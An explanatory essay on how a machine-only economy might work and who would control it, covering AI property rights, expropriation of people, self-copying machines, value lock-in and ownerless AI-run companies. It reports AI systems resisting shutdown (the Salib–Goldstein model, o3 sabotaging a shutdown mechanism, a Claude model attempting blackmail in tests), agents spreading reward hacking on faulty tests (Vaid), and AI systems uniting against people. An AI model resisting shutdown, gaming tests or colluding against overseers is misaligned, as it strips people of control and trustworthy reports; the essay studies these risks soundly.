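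In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi calls a jointly built enforcer of this kind a "treaty bot" and expects it to be of only limited help. Neural networks are opaque even to themselves, so an inspector may not understand what it finds. One party could hide a back door in the treaty bot while building it, and a less skilled party might not notice. Future behaviour is also hard to promise, because an AI system that passed inspection in January could have different software by March.

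Assadi's doubts are reasonable for today's AI systems, but rivals would not need perfect trust. If inspection let two powers devote a quarter of their resources to fighting instead of half, the steel loop would grow by 12.5 percent a year instead of 5. That gain would give AI systems a strong motive to become easier to inspect. People might gain little from the resulting peace, because they could not offer their minds for inspection in the same way or tell a trustworthy design from a fraudulent one.

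### Why AI systems might honour human titles

In his 2009 essay *Prefer Law to Values*, the economist Robin Hanson compares people in an automated economy to retirees choosing a country to live in. Retirees have no skills to sell, so they need neighbours who will respect their savings, and it matters much less whether those neighbours share their values. If robots keep the peace among themselves with the same law they apply to people, Hanson expects people to live well off their property.

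Others would bring AI systems into the legal system deliberately. Matthew Barnett (2024), in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, argues that an AI system with no lawful way to pursue its aims has a reason to deceive people or escape from them, and that legal freedoms would weaken that reason. Beren, whose argument about dwindling ownership assumes peace, warns that if people took all the surplus that independent AI agents produced, the agents would have a clear incentive to unite against people. He is unsure that people would win.

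In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein model this conflict as a game. Under present law, an AI system belongs to the company that made it. They suppose that the system's goals overlap with its owner's by 40 percent, while a replacement's would overlap by 80 percent. The owner then has good reason to shut the first system down, and the system has good reason to resist. Threatening to punish it would do little to deter it, since it already expects to be shut down. Promising not to shut it down would not help much either, because people could break the promise later.

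Salib and Goldstein propose that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. An agreement by people and AI systems never to destroy each other would be unenforceable, because if one side broke it, the other would not be left to sue. But courts could enforce millions of small contracts, such as one in which people provide computing power in return for a cure for a disease. Each side would then lose a profitable relationship if it destroyed the other.

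An example with invented numbers shows how trade could keep the peace, and when it could stop doing so. Suppose peace without trade is worth 50 to each side. A side that attacks while the other stays peaceful gets 80 and leaves its victim with nothing, and if both attack, each gets 20. Attacking is then the better choice whatever the other side does. Now add trade worth 5 a year to each side. If both discount the future at 10 percent a year, that trade is worth 50 today, so peace is worth 100, more than the 80 from a surprise attack. But if people's work loses value and trade is worth only 2 a year, peace is worth 70 and attacking is again the better choice. Even when peace is worth 100, each side has to trust the other, because a side that stays peaceful while the other attacks gets nothing.

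Salib and Goldstein expect comparative advantage to give people something to sell for longer than many think, which may protect them during the transition. In a machine-only economy, however, people do no work, so they could trade only what they own, and an attacker could take it.

### Fear of being next

Assadi's version is better suited to a machine-only economy because it does not depend on people being useful. The other 49 American states could seize Alaska's wealth, which he puts at roughly $1 trillion, by amending the constitution or by fighting a war they would easily win. He thinks they hold back mainly because every other owner would fear being next and would stop working and investing. In the same way, AI owners would leave human property alone to keep their own property safe.

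Assadi's evidence that such fears do economic damage comes from Russia after the revolution. Between 1918 and 1921 the Bolsheviks nationalised industry, took peasants' crops and banned private trade. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), an interview with podcast host Daniel Filan, he says industrial output fell by 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent. A world war and a civil war caused part of this collapse. The Bolsheviks also attacked nearly everyone's property, so the episode is much better evidence against abolishing property than against robbing one defenceless group.

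In the interview, Filan raises the problem that AI systems that still do useful work could agree to take property only from owners who do not. Assadi replies that today's useful systems will become obsolete when better ones arrive and will then want to live on their savings, so they would not want to establish a rule that the useless lose everything. This argument works only if AI progress continues and old systems keep both their property and their aims. If owners could keep upgrading an AI system, it might never expect to become useless. Assadi asks why people could not be upgraded too, but Filan thinks machines would be much easier to modify.

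*Won't AIs need the rule of law?* rejects the comparison between human and AI owners. A farmer who takes eggs from a hen does not get a reputation as a thief, and AI systems could likewise respect one another's property but not people's. The supplement also describes a city whose laws give mice most of the property and let them make all the big decisions. Nobody could predict when the human residents would revolt, but they would surely end up in charge.

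How much fear of being next it would take to protect people depends on how much they own. Suppose people own a fraction *h* of all wealth, and AI owners could seize it without a fight and divide it in proportion to what they already have. An AI owner with wealth *w* would then have *w* ÷ (1 − *h*). If the seizure also created a probability *q* that this owner would later lose everything, its expected wealth would be

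*w* × (1 − *q*) ÷ (1 − *h*).

This is less than *w* only if *q* is greater than *h*. When people own 90 percent of the economy, a seizure makes AI owners ten times as rich, and only a risk above 90 percent would deter them. When people own 2 percent, a risk of just over 2 percent is enough to deter them. A falling human share would therefore make people's remaining property less tempting to steal. The most dangerous time would be when people still owned most of the economy but had lost the ability to defend it. Any damage to production or cost of fighting would make seizure less attractive at every stage.

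If AI systems all regarded people as hens, *q* would be zero and even a small human fortune would be worth taking. Reliable agreements among AI systems would also lower *q*, because the systems could rob people and still trust one another's promises not to steal among themselves. So the inspections that ended wasteful fighting could also remove people's main protection.

People might still be able to inflict heavy losses in response to a seizure. Assadi notes that insurgents and terrorists often do a lot of damage to much stronger opponents, and Filan adds that the more valuable the AI systems' property is, the more there is to destroy. But Filan also notes that AI systems might be far better at guarding it.

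### Groups that could not defend what they owned

No historical case is an exact parallel, because even the weakest groups of people could work, fight or have children with their conquerors. The closest cases suggest that owners who cannot defend themselves often lose part of their wealth, and that others can take it without endangering the takers' own property.

Retired people are the most encouraging example. Many own a great deal, do no paid work and could not defeat the young in a fight. They keep their property because they can vote, they have working relatives, and most workers expect to be old themselves. The last reason resembles Assadi's argument about obsolete AI systems. The other two would not protect people who had lost their political power if AI systems did not care about them.

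The Indian princes kept their property long after losing their independence. Assadi points out that some royal houses held their lands throughout British rule. The British found the princes useful because they governed large areas cheaply and supplied troops. After independence in 1947, the princes gave up their states in return for pensions that India guaranteed in its constitution. By 1971 they had no armies and no role in government, and parliament amended the constitution to abolish the pensions after about two decades. Many princes kept their palaces, and other Indians did not conclude that their own property was at risk.

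Japan's samurai lost their income faster. Carvalho cites them as experts overtaken by technology, since the best swordsmen in the world were no match for conscripted peasants with modern rifles. In 1876 the government replaced the samurai's hereditary stipends with bonds that paid most of them much less. Some rebelled the following year, and the conscript army defeated them. Here too, the state took much of a once-powerful group's income, but not all of it.

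The Cherokee had treaties with the United States, and many had taken up the kind of farming President Jefferson had encouraged. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land. The federal government did not protect that land from the state and its settlers, and in 1838 the army forced most of the remaining Cherokee to leave. Assadi argues that this policy harmed the United States, because other tribes became less willing to trust its offers and the wars with them grew more costly. But the settlers stayed confident in their own titles, because they saw a clear line between themselves and the Cherokee and had little fear of being next. This case counts heavily against relying on fear of being next to protect people.

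Assadi accepts that expropriation can be rational. His clearest example is Tasmania, where European settlers killed most of the native people in a war and sent the survivors to a penal colony. The Tasmanians had far simpler technology and no central authority the settlers could negotiate with. He infers that people would be in the most danger if a powerful and separate society of AI systems appeared suddenly. If many kinds of AI system gradually joined mixed organisations, the line between people and machines would be harder to draw. He compares that outcome to the present economy, in which Amazon does not rob a man selling ice cream on the beach. But the ice-cream seller can call police whom Amazon does not control.

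Giving AI systems property would help create this mixture, but it would also create non-human owners who could slowly outgrow people. Beren's proposal to prevent self-supporting AI populations would avoid that, but it would leave AI systems with no property to protect. Under Assadi's plan, people would accept a smaller share in the hope of making it safer. This is worthwhile only if AI systems with property would regard people as fellow owners.

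## Once established, would it last?

Suppose machines already run the whole economy, make everything they need and respect one another's property. They could still break down together, or they could keep running after the market among them had disappeared. If one company bought all the others, steel would still move from the mill to the robot factory, but on the company's orders rather than through a sale. The machines could therefore last much longer than the market, and some of the best ways to protect the machines would eliminate the market.

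### A thousand factories with the same flaw

If 1,000 factories run on 1,000 different AI systems, each with a 1 percent chance of failing in any year, about ten factories will fail each year, and the others can rebuild them. If all the factories run on the same system, the average is still ten failures a year, but in any given year either every factory fails or none does. The chance of a total failure within a century is then 63 percent. After a total failure, no factory would be left to make spare parts, and the economy might never restart.

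Firms might take this risk anyway. Software costs almost nothing to copy, so the best system for running a steelworks could soon run nearly every steelworks.

Shared errors could also distort prices. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, consider AI agents that shop for people and sometimes misjudge what they want. Prices still reflect what people want if each buyer is small and the mistakes are independent and average out to zero, but not if the agents share a bias. The same should apply to AI systems that buy steel for robot companies. If they all overrated one alloy, its price would rise and mines would expand to supply metal that robots didn't need.

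### How bad habits spread among AI agents

AI systems can also pick up flaws from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code always failed. The instructions told agents not to rig their code to pass the test and to report any task they could not complete. When working alone, 7 percent of agents cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

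An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but about a third of the agents that then saw the rejected code cheated too. Vaid also planted one persistent cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, in which every agent saw the work of six neighbours. Three rounds after the first sign of spread, 30 percent of agents were cheating in networks where honest agents stayed silent, compared with 12 percent where honest agents posted warnings.

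Groups can also get stuck in positions that their members would not choose alone. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeatedly asked agents which of two opinions they supported, after telling them what the rest of the group thought. Let *m* be the balance of opinion, from −1 if everyone supports B to +1 if everyone supports A. The chance that an agent chooses A closely follows

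½ × (1 + tanh(*β* × (*m* + *h*))),

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to +1, *β* measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and *h* measures their own leaning towards A.

If *β* is 2 and *h* is 0.1, an agent chooses A 60 percent of the time in an evenly divided group, but only 3 percent of the time when everyone else supports B. A large group that starts out supporting B can then stay about 96 percent in favour of B for a very long time. If *h* is 0.3, the group soon returns to A. In one experiment, De Marzo and colleagues added 35 agents that always supported B to a group of 50. The group kept supporting B after those agents were removed. On a question where the original agents' own leaning was stronger, adding even 225 such agents had no lasting effect.

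These experiments are a limited guide to a whole economy. Vaid used only programming tasks and planted the first cheat in most experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, so an economy that used several different models might contain the damage. The agents also had no customers. A steelworks that faked its quality tests would sell steel that broke, and robot makers would buy from another supplier. The results are more worrying for work whose faults take years to appear, such as building a dam.

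Simple defences can also work well. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) designed messages that persuaded agents to adopt a cause, such as saving whales or the supremacy of AI, and recruit others to it. Harmful causes spread less easily than harmless ones, and a short warning in an agent's instructions made the agent almost immune. But whoever writes the warning has to know what to warn about, and in a machine-only economy the writer would be another AI system.

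### Machines that make too many machines

A market could also change because some machines make more copies of themselves than others. Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether prices could limit the spread of such machines. Their model starts with human consumers, who own the firms and a fixed supply of electricity. Each firm runs one machine. Software determines how much of the machine's output becomes new machines and how much becomes goods for people, and every new machine gets a copy of that software.

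The table gives an example with invented numbers. There are 100 units of electricity, each machine lasts a year, and *H* machines produce 400 × *H* ÷ (*H* + 100) in total.

| Machines | Output | Needed to replace machines | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 133 | 50 | 83 |
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 200 | 267 | 200 | 67 |
| 300 | 300 | 300 | 0 |

People do best with 100 machines, each making one replacement and one unit of consumer goods. This arrangement is a market equilibrium, because firms cannot earn more at the going prices and supply equals demand for every good. Ely and Szentes call an equilibrium evolutionarily stable if a few machines with altered software can never increase their share of all machines.

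Suppose a copying error produces a machine that makes 1.1 copies of itself and only 0.9 units of consumer goods. If buyers can read its software perfectly, prices can stop it from spreading. In the example, electricity costs each firm one unit of consumer goods, which an ordinary machine just covers. The altered machine produces too little to cover it, so if nobody will pay for its copies, its owner switches it off. But even if buyers have perfect information, altered machines would spread if they sold for the same price as ordinary ones, because their owners would lose nothing by running them.

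If buyers cannot tell the machines apart, the altered type gets as much electricity as any other and at first grows by 10 percent a generation. Types that make even more copies can then overtake it. The only stable equilibrium is shown in the last row of the table, where 300 machines use all the electricity to replace themselves. People get nothing, even though they own every firm and all the electricity, and could unplug any machine.

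Ely and Szentes prove that unless inspections are perfect, some alteration is small enough to get through. Suppose buyers estimate how many copies a machine has made, with errors of up to 10 percent either way that become steadily rarer towards that limit. They can be sure a machine is altered only if its reading is higher than any ordinary machine could produce. A machine that makes 5 percent too many copies reads that high 12.5 percent of the time. If buyers then destroy its copies, its numbers change by a factor of 1.05 × 0.875, or about 0.92, and it dies out. But a machine that makes 1 percent too many is detected only 0.5 percent of the time, so its numbers grow by a factor of about 1.005.

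The proof assumes that errors become vanishingly rare near the limit. If every error up to 10 percent were equally likely, buyers would have a 5 percent chance of catching the machine with 1 percent too many copies, and that machine could die out. The model also includes no government that could recall altered machines, and it depends on small copying errors, which good engineering might nearly eliminate.

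A machine-only economy that had reached the last row would be hard to change from within. A machine that made less than one copy of itself would disappear, and there would be too little electricity for any machine to make more than one. But the market would hardly matter any more, because the prices of machines and electricity are both zero in this equilibrium, so firms gain nothing by trading.

### AI systems that redesign themselves

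Boudry and Friederich suggest that advanced AI systems might plan their own development instead of changing through copying errors. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models this as an ever-branching tree in which each program designs the next. In the model, people decide how much computing power each program gets. A machine-only economy would have to allocate it some other way, such as by profit, but the mathematics does not depend on how the choice is made.

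A program's long-run success depends on its descendants as well as its own performance. Suppose one family of programs repeatedly quadruples its computing power in one generation and loses three quarters of it in the next. After ten generations, it is back where it started. A family that grows 10 percent every generation is by then 2.6 times its original size.

Harris finds that such a population need not become more successful over time, or even stabilize. It does settle on the most successful design it can reach if success has an upper limit and every program has some fixed chance of making a "locked" copy that reproduces itself unchanged. Harris's model leaves out communication between AI systems, which Vaid's experiments suggest could matter a great deal.

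### One company instead of many

In 1933 the economist Frank Knight observed that the prospect of monopoly profits gives every firm a reason to keep expanding. Hadfield and Koh review the usual explanations for why no firm has taken over the whole economy, such as the difficulty of coordinating and motivating large numbers of people. These explanations may not apply to AI systems, which can share information almost instantly and need not dislike work. A firm can also copy an improvement from one factory to all its others.

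The largest firm could then keep pulling ahead. For example, if costs fall by 20 percent each time a company's total past output doubles, a company that has made twice as much steel as its rival can undercut it by 20 percent, take its customers and lower its own costs even faster. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* describes another possibility, in which one company or country claims unowned resources elsewhere in the solar system. That company or country might gain a billion times as much energy as the Earth receives from the Sun, and so outgrow everyone else without a war.

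But AI could also make it easier for separate companies to work together. Hadfield and Koh discuss AI agents that can read each other's source code. Such an agent could run a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. If two agents ran it, neither could gain by cheating, because changing its program would end the cooperation. Companies might then get many of the benefits of a merger without merging. Pricing algorithms have already learned to keep prices high without any agreement, in laboratories and in real markets. A market with hundreds of legally separate companies could therefore behave almost as if it had only one.

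Merging all the companies into one would not by itself stop the machines, since a planner could use von Neumann's method to find the fastest-growing mix of outputs. But it would remove the rivals that might otherwise replace a badly run company. The remaining company could keep spare factories that ran on different software, which competing firms might consider a waste. If it used the same software everywhere, though, one flaw could shut down all its factories.

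### Could a goal last for millions of years?

A single owner might want to fix the economy's purpose permanently. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that once AI can do every task as well and as cheaply as a person, institutions run by AI could pursue almost any goal for millions, perhaps trillions, of years.

The first step is to store the goal without damage. If each copy of the data has a 1 percent chance of corruption, the majority of three copies is wrong about 0.03 percent of the time. With nine copies, that falls to about one time in 80 million. Owners could spread the copies around the world so that no local disaster could destroy them all. Even an eruption that blocked sunlight for years would not stop machines that ran on nuclear power.

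An AI system has to learn in order to be useful, and learning could change its goals. Finnveden and colleagues suggest resetting AI systems often, having less experienced copies supervise them, and starting up the original version to judge difficult cases. Vaid's results offer some support for resets. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted on one problem cheated on the next problem 70 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for agents that had seen none. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39 percent.

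Finnveden and colleagues also propose letting many copies vote, and giving them somewhat different backgrounds because voting works only if the copies make different mistakes. The experiments on conformity suggest that the copies should also vote before hearing one another's views.

One participant in *The Control Problem*, a forum discussion, objects that error correction cannot protect every level of a system's operation. Finnveden and colleagues partly agree, since they accept that perfectly stored software can still develop new goals through learning. No one has tested whether their other safeguards would prevent this for millions of years.

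Robin Hanson raised a broader objection in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of a 2022 book by the philosopher William MacAskill. Companies, cities and nations can outlive their members by centuries, but their values change, and people have to keep repairing software even though it can last forever. Hanson also finds it easy to imagine a world of immortal AI systems that still compete. His examples are good evidence about organisations that must adapt to rivals, but weaker evidence about a ruler that has no rivals and can forbid change.

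Finnveden and colleagues largely assume an institution that already has unchallenged economic and military power, so it can ban faster or less careful AI systems and even halt technological progress. Competing companies could not do this, so a company that checked every important decision with a hundred fresh copies of its AI would lose business to one that did not.

*Persistent Path-Dependence* (MacAskill, Forethought, 2025) describes how several powers might last side by side. If defence became much easier than attack, none could conquer the others. They could also sign treaties and build AI systems to enforce them. Once they had discovered every important technology, no new invention would upset the balance. A market could survive under this arrangement, though the powers would have stopped competing for territory.

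MacAskill also argues that rulers would not need a permanent solution at the start, because they could use ten secure years to arrange another 20, and those to arrange another 40. But longer periods would not be enough to make their rule last if the risk of failure at each step stayed the same. With a 10 percent risk at each step, the chance of completing ten steps is 35 percent. If the risk starts at 10 percent and halves at every step, the chance of never failing is about 81 percent.

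### When another machine no longer pays

Growth would end long before a million years had passed. Even a billionfold increase in energy would support growth of 20 percent a year for only about 114 years. Poorer ores and limited energy on Earth could slow growth much sooner.

An economy that had stopped growing would still need new materials to replace what it lost. If machines last ten years and recyclers recover 95 percent of their copper, half the copper is lost after about 135 years, compared with nearly 7,000 years if they recover 99.9 percent. Recycling and a steady source of energy would therefore matter more than fast construction.

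A limited energy supply could keep the economy's size fairly stable. If the electricity supply in the 300-machine economy fell by a tenth, not all the machines could replace themselves. But as their number fell, each would get more electricity, and the decline would stop at 270. If the supply kept falling, the economy would keep shrinking.

The end of growth would also remove the main reason to reinvest. In von Neumann's model the interest rate equals the growth rate, so the return on a new machine falls to zero when growth does. In the example with 100 units of electricity, every machine after the hundredth adds less to output than replacing it uses up. An owner who wanted anything besides machines would stop at 100 machines and have 100 units a year to spend.

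Something would then have to determine how that surplus was used. Owners might want research, bigger reserves or monuments, and AI systems that enjoyed things might consume some of it. If nobody wanted the surplus, firms could not sell it and would have to build more machines or leave some existing ones idle.

Companies that wanted only a return might stop replacing their machines at this point. But the economy might not collapse, because companies that kept replacing theirs could take over the unused electricity. The machines could outlast the reason for building them, as they do in Ely and Szentes's equilibrium. Their owners might still trade parts, but would no longer have a reason to lend, borrow or invest in expansion.

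### Could people come back?

Supporting people would be easier in some ways after growth had ended, because a group that gave them a constant share of its output would no longer fall behind its rivals. If it kept its electricity and replaced its machines, it could give away its surplus forever without shrinking. This would work only if its rivals respected its claim to the electricity.

An economy that went from 300 machines to 200 would have 67 units a year to spare, two thirds of the most it could ever provide. But in Ely and Szentes's model, people would have to restore the old software as well as switch off 100 machines. By then, every machine puts all its output into copies, however much electricity it gets, so the remaining 200 would use the extra electricity to replace the missing ones. Restoring the old software would work only if someone had kept it and people could make the machines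 run it.

A widespread breakdown might give people a chance to regain a role in the economy, since nobody else would be left to repair the machines. They would need food in the meantime, and skills that their families might not have used for generations. Timothy B. Lee thinks it could take decades to restart today's chip plants without their staff, which suggests how hard the repairs would be.

A revolt would probably fail against a single dominant ruler that did not depend on human soldiers. Finnveden and colleagues expect that such a ruler could easily watch anyone who might become a threat, and could build loyal AI systems that far outnumbered people.

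People would have a better chance of returning if the economy's founders had planned for it. Finnveden and colleagues think an institution could preserve democratic control of future decisions, among other goals. An institution could also resist all changes except those chosen by certain people. The copies and checks that could otherwise keep people out forever could then keep a way back open for their descendants, even if nobody used it for a thousand years.

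## Who would be in control in practice?

If the founders of a machine-only economy left a plan for people to return, somebody would still need the power to make the machines follow it. Three tests help identify who has that power.

- Who can redirect the economy, for example from making robots to growing food?
- Who can stop it, or a large part of it?
- Who can replace those who run it?

Electricity workers on strike can stop most of a country's industry, but they can't choose what it makes. A minister may be able to dismiss the head of the railways without knowing how to run a train. Using a power also has drawbacks, and people who could stop the economy only by starving themselves would struggle to make the threat believable.

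Human shareholders, governments or the AI systems that manage essential services might be in control. Nobody might be, if competitive pressure determined what everyone did. Shareholders have the clearest legal claim, since people ultimately own nearly every company today, but American law may already allow companies to have no human owners.

### A company that nobody owns

A limited liability company (LLC) can own property, sign contracts and go to court. Its owners, called members, write its rules in an operating agreement. In *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* (2019), the law professor Shawn Bayern explains how software could end up in charge of an LLC. Suppose a woman owns 100 vending machines.

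1. She forms an LLC and transfers the machines to it.
2. The operating agreement gives legal force to the decisions of a program that sets prices, orders snacks and hires people to refill the machines.
3. The agreement also lets the company continue without members. Under the model law behind more than twenty states' LLC statutes, a company dissolves after 90 days in a row with no members, but its agreement can change that rule.
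4. She resigns.

The company still owns the machines and the money in its bank account, and nobody owns the company. The program is not a legal person, but the company is, and the program can use the company's rights. As the legal scholar Lynn LoPucki points out in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), these include the rights to hire lawyers and spend money on political campaigns. The program could also form more companies and put other programs in charge of them.

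Lawyers often object to this argument that a court would call the result absurd, or would find that legislators never meant to allow it. In *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, Bayern (2019) doubts that courts would have much opportunity to intervene. Someone who sells a house to the company doesn't need to see its operating agreement, and could hardly demand the house back later just because software had bought it.

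He also thinks a ban would be hard to draft. The woman could remain a member but sign a contract never to change the agreement, or the company could have thousands of members who can act only unanimously. Either way, the company would have human owners who controlled nothing. GovTech reports that Delaware's secretary of state has said AI probably could not start an LLC because the process involves various "human touches". Bayern's method avoids this obstacle because a person starts the company and then leaves.

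LoPucki expects companies without human controllers to do best at crime, since a program cannot be arrested or deterred by punishment. He also doubts that governments could stop them, because most governments do not know who controls the companies they register, and a company can move to a place with looser rules. A 2021 federal law would have required most American companies to report who owns or controls them, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States.

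### What legislators have done

Several states have passed laws against AI personhood. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Tennessee followed in April 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *News-Tennessee-AI-Bills-Signed-April-2026* (2026). Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2. Cody Maynard, who supports the bill, argues that AI is a man-made tool and should have no more rights than a hammer, according to SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. A Kentucky legislator also wants to prevent people from using AI to avoid criminal liability, according to James's *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (2026).

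The Regulatory Review objects that these laws settle the question permanently, although later legislatures could repeal them. The laws also may not cover companies like the vending-machine firm, where the legal person is the company and not the program. Unless courts read the laws broadly, they stop an AI system from owning a factory in its own name but not from running a company that owns one.

Delaware may go in the other direction. A state committee has drafted a bill for an "artificial intelligence company", which an AI agent would manage for a single owner. The legislature will not consider it until 2027, according to Spotlight Delaware (2026). The state's secretary of state and the head of Norm Ai, which is helping to develop the scheme, argue in Fortune (2026) that it would make AI agents' conduct visible and accountable.

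On paper, people would keep a good deal of control. Under the Delaware General Assembly's draft *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), the owner could change the company's purpose and the AI agent's training. Applicants would have to swear they could shut the agent down, and a state official could order the company dissolved. If the company lost its AI manager, the owner would have to run it personally and name another AI manager within 30 days.

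These powers would be less useful if the owner could not understand the business. Owners would also have less reason to watch the business closely, because under the draft, if the company had enough capital, they would not normally be liable for what the AI agent did. They would be liable if they used the company for fraud or should have known that it was acting outside its stated purpose. *Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company*, in the lawyer's newsletter The Innovation Attorney, raises the question of whether courts in other states would respect this protection.

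The draft bars one AI company from owning another, but an ordinary Delaware LLC could own one. Human control would then depend on who controlled the LLC, and LoPucki thinks governments cannot find that out. He also argues that states compete for companies' fees by regulating them less. Delaware collects more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue, from over two million companies. Its secretary of state has told the committee that a new type of company could bring in more.

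Hadfield and Koh describe two ways to assign legal responsibility for what an AI agent does. The law could require every agent to have a registered human or company behind it, or it could make the agent a legal person with assets that courts can seize. Registration is limited because the law rarely holds people responsible for harm they could not foresee or prevent. Making the agent a legal person has a different problem, since nobody else need be in charge of it. Delaware's draft combines the two approaches, with a named owner and a company that has its own money.

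### Owners who cannot check

Shareholders lost day-to-day control of large companies long before AI. In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means observed that big American companies had so many scattered shareholders that managers ran the companies largely as they pleased. But shareholders could still vote to dismiss the managers, or sell to a buyer who would, because other people knew how to do the job. If AI systems ran the company, shareholders would need a way to tell whether the systems were running it badly.

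Suppose an AI manager makes a million decisions a day, 50 of them harmful, and human staff check 100 at random. On average, a harmful decision turns up in the sample once every 200 days, and in that time the manager makes 10,000 harmful decisions. Finding one could still be useful, since it may lead staff to the rest. But if the harm comes from a single disastrous decision, the chance that anyone checks it is 1 in 10,000. Staff could improve the odds by concentrating on the riskiest decisions, if they can identify them.

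Human review can also make decisions worse. Suppose the AI manager gets 20 percent of its yes-or-no decisions wrong. A human reviewer catches 30 percent of the mistakes but also overturns 5 percent of the correct decisions. Out of 1,000 decisions, the reviewer corrects 60 and spoils 40. If the AI manager improves and gets only 10 percent wrong, the same reviewer corrects 30 and spoils 45, so the company does better without the review.

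Hadfield and Koh describe a more general result for decisions of this kind, which is that whoever corrects the most mistakes for each one they introduce should decide last. They think this is likely to be a person today but don't think it has to be. The result depends on what counts as a mistake, however. Some of the 45 decisions that the reviewer "spoiled" may have been profitable for the company but bad for its neighbours. A company that counted only lost profits would dismiss a reviewer whom the neighbours wanted to keep.

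Shareholders might keep control of their dividends after losing control of the business. An order to pay out half the profits is simple, and anyone can see whether a payment has arrived, whereas an order to avoid harming people is much harder to check. Shareholders could therefore go on receiving money from an economy they could no longer redirect, until the systems running it stopped paying them.

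### Who can afford to switch it off?

An AI system that runs a city's water supply could have a lot of control without owning anything or wanting to rule. Suppose the city stores enough drinking water for five days, and installing a different system would take 30. The city council has the legal right to remove the AI system, but if it did, the city would run out of water 25 days before a replacement was ready. If the council kept a second system and trained staff ready to take over within two days, it could remove the first at any time. The council's control therefore depends on whether it can replace the system before the city runs out of water.

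Spare systems cost money, and trained staff may become hard to find. Carvalho fears that people who must compete with AI will put less effort into learning skills and will have fewer skilled people to learn from. Kulveit and colleagues expect this to begin before machines can do the work, because neither firms nor students want to invest in skills that may soon be worthless. So a city could lose the ability to replace its AI system without anyone deciding that it should.

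A single supplier can already stop many computer systems at once. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded thousands of flights. Technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand. Although CrowdStrike could accidentally stop an airline from flying, it had no control over where the airline flew.

Carvalho suggests that leading AI companies could also deliberately cut off software that a country's economy depends on, with an effect like that of a national strike. The people running an AI company would hold this power as long as its systems obeyed them.

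AI systems might not always let people turn them off. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments from 2025 in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism and one of Anthropic's Claude models tried to blackmail people who appeared to be about to shut it down. Researchers set up these situations as tests, so the results show that such behaviour is possible but not how common it would be. In the city with five days of water, though, the AI system would not have to resist, because the council would keep it running.

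### Why governments have needed their people

A government can change the rules for every company at once, close a company down or take it over. If it still had forces that obeyed it, it would be more likely to be in control than any group of shareholders, though it might not use its power on behalf of ordinary people.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways people keep institutions working in their interest. One is deliberate, as when they vote, strike or boycott a company. The other works even when nobody intends it, because institutions need people's work and cooperation. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so even a selfish ruler has reasons to keep people healthy and educated. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that investing in education under authoritarian rule helped South Korea and Taiwan become democracies.

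Suppose a government can spend $100 on a school or on a data centre. The school's pupils will later pay an extra $150 in taxes, while the data centre will bring in $130. Even leaders who don't care about children then have a financial reason to choose the school. But if the pupils will never have jobs, the school will bring in no taxes. The government may still build it to please voters or because it is the right thing to do, but it no longer has a financial reason to.

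Elections might continue without giving people much control. Politicians could come to rely on AI systems to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. A minister who signed bills that no human could understand would be much like a shareholder who could not check the company. Regulators may also know too little about the AI systems they are supposed to supervise. Hadfield and Koh point out that a regulator can test a finished car, but that evaluating an advanced AI model may require access to training data and methods that its developer keeps secret.

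Kulveit and colleagues warn that using one institution to correct another could move the problem instead of solving it. If the government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, it would no longer depend on people for taxes, but they would depend on it for food. Stronger democracy would help only if voters could still form their own opinions, but AI systems might by then supply most of their news and much of their company. Harmful ideologies have always needed living followers to spread them, which limited the damage they could do, but AI systems could spread an ideology even if it destroyed its believers.

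Being needed has often not been enough to secure good treatment, which weakens this argument. Plantation owners needed enslaved people's work but gave them no rights. Workers gained influence mainly when they could organise and could refuse to work without being killed or starved. Losing economic value would still take away one way people have won better treatment, so good treatment would become less secure, though it would not necessarily end.

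### What oil-rich countries suggest

Some governments already get most of their money from sources other than their citizens' work. Political scientists call them rentier states, and most of them rely on oil revenue. Kulveit and colleagues use them to show how a government can become less answerable to its people when it does not have to tax them and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite.

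In *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025) build on the same comparison to argue that once AI does the valuable work, powerful people will invest in AI instead of in other people, just as rulers of oil states often neglect their citizens. They expect companies to stop hiring junior staff, then replace workers from the bottom up. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose control altogether, whereas Drago and Laine worry more about a few people holding it.

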